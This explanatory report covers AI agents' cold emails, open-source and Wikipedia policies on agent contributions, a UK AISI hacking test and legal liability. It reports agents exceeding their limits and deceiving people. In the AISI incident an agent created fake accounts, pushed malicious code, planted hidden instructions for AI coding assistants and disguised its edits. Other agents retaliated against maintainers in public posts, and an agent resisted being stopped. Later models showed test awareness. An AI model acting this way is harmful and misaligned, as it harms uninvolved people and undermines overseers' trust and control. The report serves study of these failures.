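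A request for money didn't always anger the recipient. JayJay, who makes database software, received an offer of research on his competitors for $20 and wrote that he couldn't fault the targeting. The offer Smith received cost about the same, but it came from a rival for his own job. Tangermann objected to the emotional pressure as well as the request. Kudzu irritated Koebler even though it apparently asked only for attention.

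Relevance sometimes helped, mainly by getting people to read on. Christopher, the iLands agent that wrote to Kgomo, argued that Kgomo's publishing tool had misidentified its main competitor, and Kgomo found the argument worth thinking about. But relevance made things worse for Smith, since the agents were on his beat. JayJay explains that relevance may soon stop helping anyone, because an agent can now mention the recipient's product and something they wrote in every cold email, which used to show that a person had spent a few minutes on them.

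Kgomo argues that he can dismiss an irrelevant pitch in half a sentence but has to evaluate a plausible criticism of his own work, so better emails could take up more of recipients' time in total than bad ones. Some of these emails might still be worth the time. JayJay allows that agents might make useful introductions, though neither he nor Kgomo reported buying anything.

In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote in May about promotional emails that AI had tailored to his work and people had sent from their own accounts. He considered them worse than ordinary mass promotion because the supposed connection to his writing was dishonest. Smith also hated the first email he received, but it corrected him rather than flattering him, so there is less to learn from it about flattery.

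Disclosure can't explain the different reactions in the table, because the agents disclosed what they were in every email that these recipients described in detail. JayJay gave them credit for this and said he preferred a labelled email to an automated one made to look handwritten. But he also compared the labelled emails to a recorded sales call, which is still unwelcome when it is identified as a recording. Measuring how much disclosure helps would require sending comparable emails without it.

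The emails also varied too little to test whether naming a responsible human would help. Codega could trace Valdris to a user called "Maltrix", but a recipient can't phone someone with only a username. Kgomo proposes that an agent's email should show whose authority the agent is using, what that authority covers and how to reach a person who can stop the agent.

His proposal would also help settle what counts as spam. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk. Nearly all of the iLands agents' emails meet that definition if iLands is considered the sender, but a single tailored email may not if each agent is considered a separate sender.

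## How open-source projects and online communities responded to agent contributions

Rule changes usually follow a public argument and come with a date and a reason, so they show more about a community's response than angry posts from a few people. The reason given for most of the rules below is that volunteers were running out of time. Hostile behaviour by agents is rarely mentioned, and some of the rules predate the attack on Shambaugh.

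### The cost of a review

"The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not," GitHub wrote in a passage quoted in CodeRabbit's *GitHub gives maintainers a throttle for the AI pull request*. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a contributor to the forum of Modular, the company behind the Mojo programming language, estimated that adding two small text functions would take about an hour by hand or five minutes with AI.

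Suppose this contributor has five free hours a week, a volunteer has five hours a week for reviewing, and each review takes 20 minutes.

| In one week | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 5 | 60 |
| Review time needed | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 hours |
| Changes the volunteer can review | 5 | 15 |
| Changes left waiting | 0 | 45 |

The first change takes the project 20 minutes to review and is welcome if it's good. But if each volunteer can review 15 changes a week, an enthusiast who submits 60 needs four volunteers. Better code doesn't solve this, because with one volunteer, 45 changes would still be waiting at the end of the week even if all 60 were excellent. A beginner who added a handwritten change to that queue would have about a one-in-four chance of a review that week if the volunteer picked at random. An agent on a timer can submit changes without the contributor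 spending even five minutes.

The forum contributor saw AI as a way to waste less effort. If maintainers rejected the functions because of an old decision the contributor had never heard of, the contributor would lose five minutes instead of an hour. The reviewer would still spend the same 20 minutes. Expecting to spend an hour probably also did some good, because it gave people a reason to ask first whether anyone wanted the work. IT Brief New Zealand quotes a maintainer who asked how much time to spend on "something that you didn't spend any time on".

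The case for restrictions depends on humans doing the reviewing. If software could review code reliably, the 20 minutes would shrink and the case would weaken. Shambaugh wrote in his reply to MJ Rathbun that Matplotlib's policies would adapt as AI became more capable and reliable.

### Rules for agents and rules for people who use AI

LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, reserved its beginner issues for humans on 18 December 2025, almost eight weeks before Shambaugh closed Rathbun's pull request. *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (Baeder, 2025), which made the change, explains that these issues help newcomers get to know the code, so "Using AI to fix them makes no sense." LLVM adopted the rule without any quarrel with an agent, for the same reason that Rathbun later dismissed as a cover for prejudice.

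LLVM's broader policy requires a "human in the loop". The project had always received some nuisance contributions and had managed without a formal rule against them, but according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the volume of those made with language models grew during 2025. Contributors may use any tool, but the proposal in *LLVM AI tool policy* requires them to read everything the model has written before asking anyone else to read it, and to be able to answer questions about it.

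A person who pastes in generated code can meet that requirement by doing some reading, but an agent working alone can't. The policy also explicitly bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. It bans tools that publish automated reviews without a human checking them, though a reviewer can opt in to a tool that keeps a human involved. The same rules appear in LLVM's documentation for version 23.1.0.

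Matplotlib also has separate rules for agents and for people. Its *Contributing guide* allows contributors to use AI to understand existing code, get ideas or proofread. It forbids them to submit output they don't fully understand or to take on problems they couldn't solve without AI. Bots and agents may not open issues, submit pull requests or comment. The form for new pull requests has a section for disclosing AI use, and maintainers will close any AI-generated pull request for a beginner issue.

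The current guide would have required Rathbun's operator to submit the code personally, even if the operator had read it first. The rule's stated purpose is to "preserve limited core developer capacity", and the guide doesn't mention the attack.

NumPy, whose functions Rathbun's pull request swapped, is more welcoming towards generated code. Its *AI Policy* lets people submit such code if they disclose the AI use, can explain both the new code and the code around it, and write their own comments and descriptions. The scientific library silx follows NumPy's rules, but its own *Policy on generative AI* keeps easy issues for humans because the value of these issues lies in allowing "a human to learn by doing".

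### curl's bug bounty

The curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data, paid rewards to people who found security flaws, and it began receiving AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist. The case shows which milder measures fail, but it isn't evidence about agents acting alone, because most of the trouble came from humans who hoped to be paid.

LWN reports that Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried several responses to AI-assisted bug reports. He added a question to the submission form about whether the reporter had used AI, and people answered it honestly for three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He then ended the rewards at the end of January 2026, and Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty* quotes new documentation stating that the bounty "is no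 more."

Ending curl's payments for reports made more sense than adding another rule about honesty. If a report has a 2% chance of earning $500, it is worth $10 on average. Few people would spend an afternoon on a report for that amount, but many would spend five minutes. Without a reward, someone who only wants money has no reason to submit a report, while a researcher who cares about curl's security still does.

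According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

Automated tests don't filter out AI pull requests very well either. Paul Norman had planned to suggest that the developers of OpenStreetMap's website be stricter about pull requests that fail tests, but when he looked at the data, he found that most AI pull requests pass (Norman, 2026, *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*). He also expected people who make no effort to skip any policy the project might write.

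### GitHub's new controls

GitHub has given maintainers ways to restrict who can submit contributions. It announced the first on 13 February 2026, two days after the attack on Shambaugh, which was surely too soon to be a response. According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), a project can accept pull requests only from its collaborators or turn pull requests off, which also hides the old ones.

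In June, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. By the end of that month, projects could also stop people without write access from opening issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* described plans for similar limits on issues and a way to archive spam.

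The limit on open pull requests is the mildest of these controls, since anyone can still contribute. But it applies to each user separately, so it has the same weakness as a promise from each iLands agent to write only once. With a limit of two, a hundred accounts can still open 200 pull requests for a maintainer to handle.

Restricting submissions to collaborators would keep out outside agents, but it would also keep out beginners. Digital Today's *GitHub limits pull requests to curb low quality code in AI era* reports criticism that GitHub's February settings effectively block outside contributions. Some projects have accepted this consequence. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang (2026) writes that they now refuse all outside contributions. Under that rule, a beginner issue like the one Shambaugh wrote would be pointless because no newcomer could submit a solution.

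### Studies of agents' pull requests

AIDev, a dataset many researchers use, contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 code repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

Acceptance rates vary widely between studies. *VeeReview* cites an analysis by Abujadallah and colleagues of bug fixes in AIDev, in which projects rejected 46.41% of the agents' proposals. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites an earlier study in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests. Of those accepted, 54.9% were merged unchanged and the other 45% needed revision.

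*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes two direct comparisons in which agents did worse than humans. Li and colleagues found that popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than humans'. In a better-controlled comparison, Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged pull requests developers had made with Claude Code less often than the same developers' other work on the same projects.

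A high acceptance rate in Watanabe's comparison is weak evidence about a case like Rathbun's, because the developers were using an agent on projects to which they also contributed their own code. Rathbun was unknown to the project, and no identifiable human was accountable for the change.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) is closer to the Matplotlib case because it examines agents' performance fixes. Projects accepted 37% of them if they had never dealt with that agent before, where "agent" means a product such as Codex or Devin rather than an individual account. They accepted 70% if they had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. The project's history with agents in general made an even bigger difference:

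| Share of earlier agent pull requests merged | Fixes | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40% | 165 | 33% |
| Between 40% and 90% | 521 | 57% |
| Over 90% | 255 | 84% |

Agents may earn trust by doing good work, but maintainers' attitudes toward agents also differ between projects. A project whose maintainers dislike agents will have a low merge rate both before and after any particular fix. Agents that had submitted work to a project without ever having any merged had a merge rate of 31%, slightly below that of newcomers, which fits both explanations.

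#### Why projects reject them

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by hand. It attributed 126 rejections to technical failures by the agent and 110 to other causes, such as duplicates, inactivity or superseded changes. The remaining 117 could not be classified, often because the pull request was closed without comment.

They concluded that agents' failures were not the main cause of rejection, but that depends on how the unexplained cases are counted. Technical failures make up 36% of the whole sample but 53% of the cases with a known cause. Still, many rejections (110) were of code that nobody had shown to be broken but that the project had no use for, so better programming alone wouldn't have gotten it accepted.

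*Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises other studies with similar findings. In one hand-labelled sample, most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it was a duplicate, or its build or tests failed. Another study found that larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent had written them. In a further study, most rejected pull requests had no inline review comments. A maintainer might have read the code closely but been too tired to explain the rejection, or might have closed the pull request without reading it. The data doesn't distinguish between these cases, so counting comments is a poor way to measure how much of the volunteers' time agents use.

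### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

In March 2026, an agent had a dispute with Wikipedia's editors that resembled Rathbun's with Matplotlib but was much milder. The fullest account is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, whose author used Claude to help analyse the long discussion pages. The agent's posts and its operator's comments to reporters confirm the main events.

TomWikiAssist, which ran on Claude, began editing in the first week of March. It wrote several articles about AI safety and forecasting, including one on Long Bets. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the agent then disclosed what it was. In *Being Flagged*, a blog post published the next day, tom (2026) called the warning "a reasonable response to a genuine pattern".

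A Wikipedia editor posted the string of text that makes Claude models stop, and the agent stopped responding. People had used the same string against Rathbun. Another editor blocked the agent for running as an unapproved bot. The editors didn't need a new rule about AI because Wikipedia has required approval for bots for years.

A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what it had been trying to do. It replied at length and named its operator. Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. According to The Wikipedian, an editor found GitHub records showing that the operator had changed the agent's code in between.

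The agent then wrote a complaint on its discussion page. It accused the editor of using a slur, "clanker", and described the string as harassment. It also called requests for its operator's identity an attack on a private individual, although it had volunteered his name. It couldn't file a formal complaint while blocked, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider doing so. An administrator then removed its access to the discussion page. Like Rathbun, which had considered appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers, the agent seems to have thought people outside the dispute might take its side.

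On 12 March TomWikiAssist published *The Interrogation* (2026), a post about the affair. The agent called the block "Fair" and objected mainly to what followed, especially the questions about who had directed its edits. It left out its own complaint. The post names two editors, but its tone is mostly puzzled. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* called the agent's blogs "angry" in its headline, and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) used "furious", but neither word suits this post. In another passage, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the agent claimed to have been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, when it had been editing for a few days.

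The agent's blog requires every post to wait at least 24 to 48 hours before publication, to prevent "reactive posting, especially after negative events". One of its earliest posts is titled "What Would I Do If Someone Rejected My PR For Being AI?" The agent or its operator had therefore thought about this kind of situation in advance, which may be why the post was so much calmer than Rathbun's. But the rule applied to the blog, and the agent had made its accusations on Wikipedia.

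It is unclear how much of this was the agent's idea, as is usual in these cases. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of the financial company Covexent. By the agent's account, Jacobs set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and he didn't review the edits before they went live. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence that it decided to protest on its own. Jacobs considered the ban an overreaction. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I was surprised how upset some people got".

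#### The new guideline

On 20 March, Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a guideline against using language models to write or rewrite articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The previous version covered only new articles written from scratch. The two exceptions are copy-editing one's own text and help with translating articles from other Wikipedias, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026).

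The TomWikiAssist case may have contributed to the guideline, but editors had been discussing how to protect the site from agents since mid-February, and most of the pressure came from people rather than agents. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the explanation that reports about language models had been piling up and "editors were being overwhelmed". Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the agent and also proposed the guideline. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a human editor using AI.

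The guideline mainly affected humans, since the agent already lacked the approval that bots need. A tool that English Wikipedia enabled by default in September also mainly affected humans. It warns people when they paste in text containing a chatbot's metadata.

Some editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was really a person pretending to be an agent. Another replied that it made no difference to how they should proceed. Wikipedia could block the account without determining whether it was autonomous, a question that remains open in the Matplotlib case.

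### What bans throw away

The main objection to a blanket ban is that it discards good work along with bad. Stenberg's hundred useful reports led to fixes in software that runs almost everywhere, and a ban on any use of AI might have prevented some of them. Some projects also merge most of the agent pull requests they receive. If other projects reject all work involving agents, their users will wait longer for fixes that already exist.

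A ban can also lead people to hide their use of AI. On a mailing list for open-source mapping software, erentar2002 (2026), in *AI/LLM discussion thread*, would normally favour banning language models but worried that people would then use them secretly. erentar2002 thought this would be worse, because mistakes in generated code are getting rarer and harder to find, and reviewers can look more carefully if they know where the code came from. Reporters soon stopped admitting to AI use on Stenberg's form, which is evidence that people do hide it.

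Volunteer editors had spotted TomWikiAssist's writing before it said it was an agent, so its block may not be another example of honesty going unrewarded. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet addresses to hide. They blocked it too.

David Lovett, a veteran Wikipedia editor, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the new guideline but didn't think it was strict enough.

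Most of these rules allow some use of AI. NumPy and LLVM accept generated code from a person who understands it, and even Matplotlib lets people get ideas from AI. The stricter projects refuse work submitted without such a person. An operator who lets an agent submit code without reading it is asking a volunteer to read it instead.

Whether a project should make exceptions for agents that work alone depends on how often their changes are worth merging. If a merged change saves a maintainer an hour and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing saves time overall only if the project merges more than one change in three. *Merged, Not Measured* reports acceptance rates of 37% for unfamiliar agents, just above that threshold, and 70% for familiar ones, well above it. On those numbers, a project would do better to judge agents by their record than to treat them all alike. It would still need to limit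 the total number of reviews, because a volunteer with five hours a week can do only 15.

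## The UK AI Security Institute test that reached a real software project

Maintainers also review code to catch malicious changes. In July 2026, a maintainer caught one from an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing for hacking ability. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. The institute had full transcripts and later reran models from partway through the incident more than 2,000 times, so the evidence about the cause is much better than in the Matplotlib case.

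### The test

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a small practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters developers use to block hacking. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

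The public can't use the models in this state. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that invited organisations also get Mythos 5 without the filters built into Fable 5, its publicly available counterpart, so that part of the set-up is less unusual than it sounds.

In some runs, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic said this made the exercise very hard, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. The mistake probably contributed a good deal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went outside the test in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

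In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine runs (21% of its total) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one (3%). The institute counted 19 actions, most of which came from one agent's sustained effort to get harmful code into a public project.

### What the maintainer saw

The institute withholds the names of the maintainer and the project, so most of what is known comes from the agent's side. Mythos 5 had made no progress inside the practice network when it noticed that a machine there contacted GitHub. Constantin reports that it then searched for a project the machine might be downloading software from. It picked one whose developers had no connection to the test.

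*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the agent's working notes with names removed. The notes show that the agent began with a plausible bug report from a new account. If nobody responded, it planned to submit a code change as the fix. It did submit a change containing harmful code, and then created several more accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. It had researched the people it was trying to persuade. It also sent messages and files to people directly, and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

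When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 replied, "I don’t think your warning is fair". It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated analysis environment. The maintainer rejected the change.

The notes contain a fallback in case nobody answered, but no plan for somebody becoming suspicious. In the Matplotlib case, the agent MJ Rathbun had at least pressured Shambaugh under its own name, and he knew it was an agent. The maintainer here faced what looked like several people who agreed with one another.

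### Discovery and disclosure

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

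General-purpose monitoring caught the agent. Nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran, which helps explain why the behaviour lasted three days.

The institute reported the agents' activity to GitHub, which confirmed that some of it had broken the site's terms of service. Together they removed what the agents had left and notified the users Mythos 5 had dealt with. The clean-up mattered because one agent had posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and used them. The institute also contacted other affected parties before publishing its account of the incident a week after the discovery. According to iTnews, the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour.

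In August, the institute wrote that its investigations had "not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". By October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) stated outright that the incident caused none. That is fair if harm means a compromised computer, but the maintainer still had to deal with a dangerous submission and a group of invented people, and a stranger had to examine the code. The institute also admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

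Willison (2026) described the institute as having "accidentally attacked other companies", which emphasises the operator's role rather than the model's. The institute partly accepted this criticism, writing that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

### The replays

When an agent on a long task produces more text than its model can take in, the software replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, and the agent continues from that. For the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues used the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They changed its information about the maintainer and the project, but kept the exercise, the standing instructions and most of the record of earlier work the same. A simulator with no internet access made up the result of every command, so the replays affected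 nobody outside the test.

The original summary called the maintainers "personas". The researchers changed this to "people" in every version, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the internet connection was live, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. Another clarification was that nothing in the practice network used the project's software, so the attack wouldn't reach the flag even if it worked.

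The researchers tested nine versions, with 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two. They ran each version 25 times on each of ten models, for 225 runs per model and 2,250 in all, with up to 50 turns per run. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. By that measure, 42% of all runs were continued attacks.

Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, the same rate as with none. The researchers then added a section repeating that the accounts were real and out of scope, with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

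Those three runs are alarming, but the attack rate still fell from 100% to 12% with an explicit prohibition. Each sample had only 25 runs, so the 95% intervals extend down to 86% for the first rate and up to 31% for the second, which still leaves a wide gap. Facts about who would be hurt made no measurable difference. The new section containing the prohibition was also more prominent than the scattered clarifications, which may account for some of the drop.

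The test's design partly excuses the model, because even with all 16 clarifications, the summary listed the attack among the next steps. Mythos 5 was therefore reading a plan and the reasons against it in the same document. A person who took over notes like these might also be confused, though a sensible one would stop and ask.

#### Judging the attack and carrying it out

In separate runs from the same summaries, the researchers asked the models direct questions instead of letting them continue. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it attacked when it had the same information and a task to finish.

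Five other models showed the same mismatch, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

Constantin writes at the start of the article that Mythos 5 kept attacking a project run by real people "even after it was told its targets were real". That fits the replays, in which the targets were simulated, better than the July incident.

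#### Bad arguments for carrying on

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the person was part of the exercise. It cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct.

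The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task.

The one-sidedness of the arguments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real and could easily have overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion. A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, and as the attack went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during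 the runs and judged that in 18 of the 25, the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real.

Motivated reasoning can't be the full explanation either, because models often didn't consider harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about it.

#### What the replays can settle

Mythos 5 continued to attack when the researchers replayed the July incident and gave it better information, so missing information can't be the only cause. Neither can the misleading word "personas", which the researchers had removed from every version. Before the replays, it was reasonable to suppose that the agent attacked because it had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, but nobody could test that explanation from a single incident.

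Every replay behind the 100% rate began after the agent had chosen its target, opened an account and posted the bug report. In July, few of the 43 Mythos 5 runs came close to that point. The rate therefore shows how hard it was to make the agent change course once it was well into an attack, not how often it would have started one if it had known the same facts from the beginning.

The replays also cannot show how the model came to behave like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped complete tasks, whether or not it was sound. They describe their evidence as indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the behaviour.

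### Why the newer models' results are hard to read

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and an uninvolved third party offered a tempting way round the problem. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to that third party, and the main reason models gave when they held back.

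| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
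| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is much less reassuring. It mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go further. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before the turn limit.

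Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, with the rate falling from 60% to almost zero. But they also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, a test of whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or this awareness explains the better results. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently credit training. Their caution seems right, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so looking only at runs in which it never mentioned one wouldn't rule out awareness. When the researchers asked Mythos 5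 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% figure may instead overstate what it would do to a real person, because in 89% of its runs it correctly reasoned that the results of its commands were made up. The researchers left the figure out of their main replay results for this reason. They still count the model's attacks as a failure, since the targets were out of scope even in a simulation. A model's claim that it is in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is in one, since OpenAI found models reasoning this way in 0.76% of its own internal traffic, where the work was real.

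### Anthropic's assessment

In its first public statement, Anthropic focused mostly on testing and called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

By October, Anthropic's tone had changed. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published on the same day as the institute's findings, accepts that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" (quoted by Constantin) and the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

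The institute's phrase, "motivated reasoning", describes how Mythos 5 reached its conclusions, while Anthropic's describes how it treated other people. The best defence of Mythos 5 against the charge of dishonesty is that it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, which would make the fake accounts more like a move in a game than a lie. But the attacks continued in replays where the summary described the maintainers as real people, which badly weakens that defence.

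Anthropic had a commercial reason to blame the test, so its harsh judgment of its own model deserves some weight. The institute had a reason to blame the model, since the model's bad behavior draws attention away from the test's open internet connection and faulty instructions. Their two reports agree but are not fully independent, because the teams shared and discussed their findings. The institute is giving the transcripts to METR for an outside review.

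## Who is legally responsible for what an agent sends or publishes

UK AISI and Anthropic both accepted some blame for the July incident, but accepting blame in a report does not establish legal liability. There is no public sign of a lawsuit over the Matplotlib post, the AI Village thank-you notes or the iLands pitches. The legal steps taken so far are a handful of defamation suits over AI-generated text, Amazon's suit over a shopping assistant, a California statute about one defence, and the Australian government's response to a breach of a Medicare portal. Lawyers writing about cases like Matplotlib have mostly discussed what a court might do.

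### The Matplotlib post as a defamation claim

Several commentaries, including HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), call the agent's post about Scott Shambaugh defamatory, but a court might not agree. In the United States, someone suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault in doing so, and caused damage. It probably wouldn't help the defendant that software wrote the words. Volokh's *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) argues that AI output likely has the same constitutional protection as human writing, with the same exception for defamation.

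Falsity is the weakest part of the claim. "Insecurity, plain and simple" and "little fiefdom" are opinions about a dispute that readers could look up. The charge of hypocrisy relied on Shambaugh's real record. The agent wrongly claimed the 36% speed-up as its own, but that error doesn't make Shambaugh look bad.

The best candidate for a defamatory statement is the thought the agent attributed to him in quotation marks: "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that an altered quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes the speaker's meaning. A person's motive can also be a matter of fact. But the agent introduced the passage as what it thought had happened, and readers know that nobody can quote a thought, so a judge could easily treat it as a guess.

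Publication is much easier to prove. It requires only that one person other than Shambaugh read the post, which the agent uploaded to GitHub Pages, GitHub's web-hosting service.

The standard of fault depends on whether Shambaugh is a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to show only negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Shambaugh was probably a private person when the post appeared, since few people outside programming had heard of him. An operator looks negligent if they told an agent to blog often and answer comments without asking, and didn't read the post before it went up. Under the actual malice standard, not having read the post would help the operator, because they couldn't have doubted a statement they hadn't seen.

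In its second post, Rathbun used the labels "Research the target" and "Counterattack". These would be damaging in a human's notes, but they show hostility and don't prove that the writer knew a statement was false. They also came from software, and a court would need to find fault in a person or a company.

Volokh suggested another way to prove fault when he told Columbia Journalism Review that an AI company would show reckless disregard for the truth if someone alerted it to a specific libel and it did nothing. The same reasoning might apply to the operator, who by their own account heard about the angry reaction and left the post online, but it is unclear whether a court would extend it to the operator's conduct.

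Defamation would be easier to prove in Canada. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) explain in *When AI Speaks for Itself* that a plaintiff there must show that the words tend to lower the plaintiff's reputation, refer to the plaintiff and reached at least one other person. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness or an intention to harm.

Shambaugh has also said that the falsehoods did him no serious damage, so a successful claim might be worth little. HIIG points out that this kind of harm can build up slowly, as search engines, journalists and other AI systems repeat a post. That is a reasonable concern for future cases, but in this one most retellings gave Shambaugh's side of the story.

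### Four possible defendants

| Defendant | Best argument for liability | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Set the agent's goals and let it publish without review | Anonymous, and denies ordering the attack |
| OpenClaw's developers | Their software runs commands without approval by default | It is a general-purpose tool, and the operator can change the settings |
| Model provider | Its model composed the text | Nobody has publicly identified the provider |
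| GitHub | Hosted the post | Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects hosts from liability for other people's content |

The operator is the obvious defendant. Reingold and colleagues think a court could find that someone "aided, assisted and advised" an agent's defamation by giving it objectives or failing to add safeguards. An instruction such as "Don't stand down" would be useful evidence, although Shambaugh would have to show it came from the operator.

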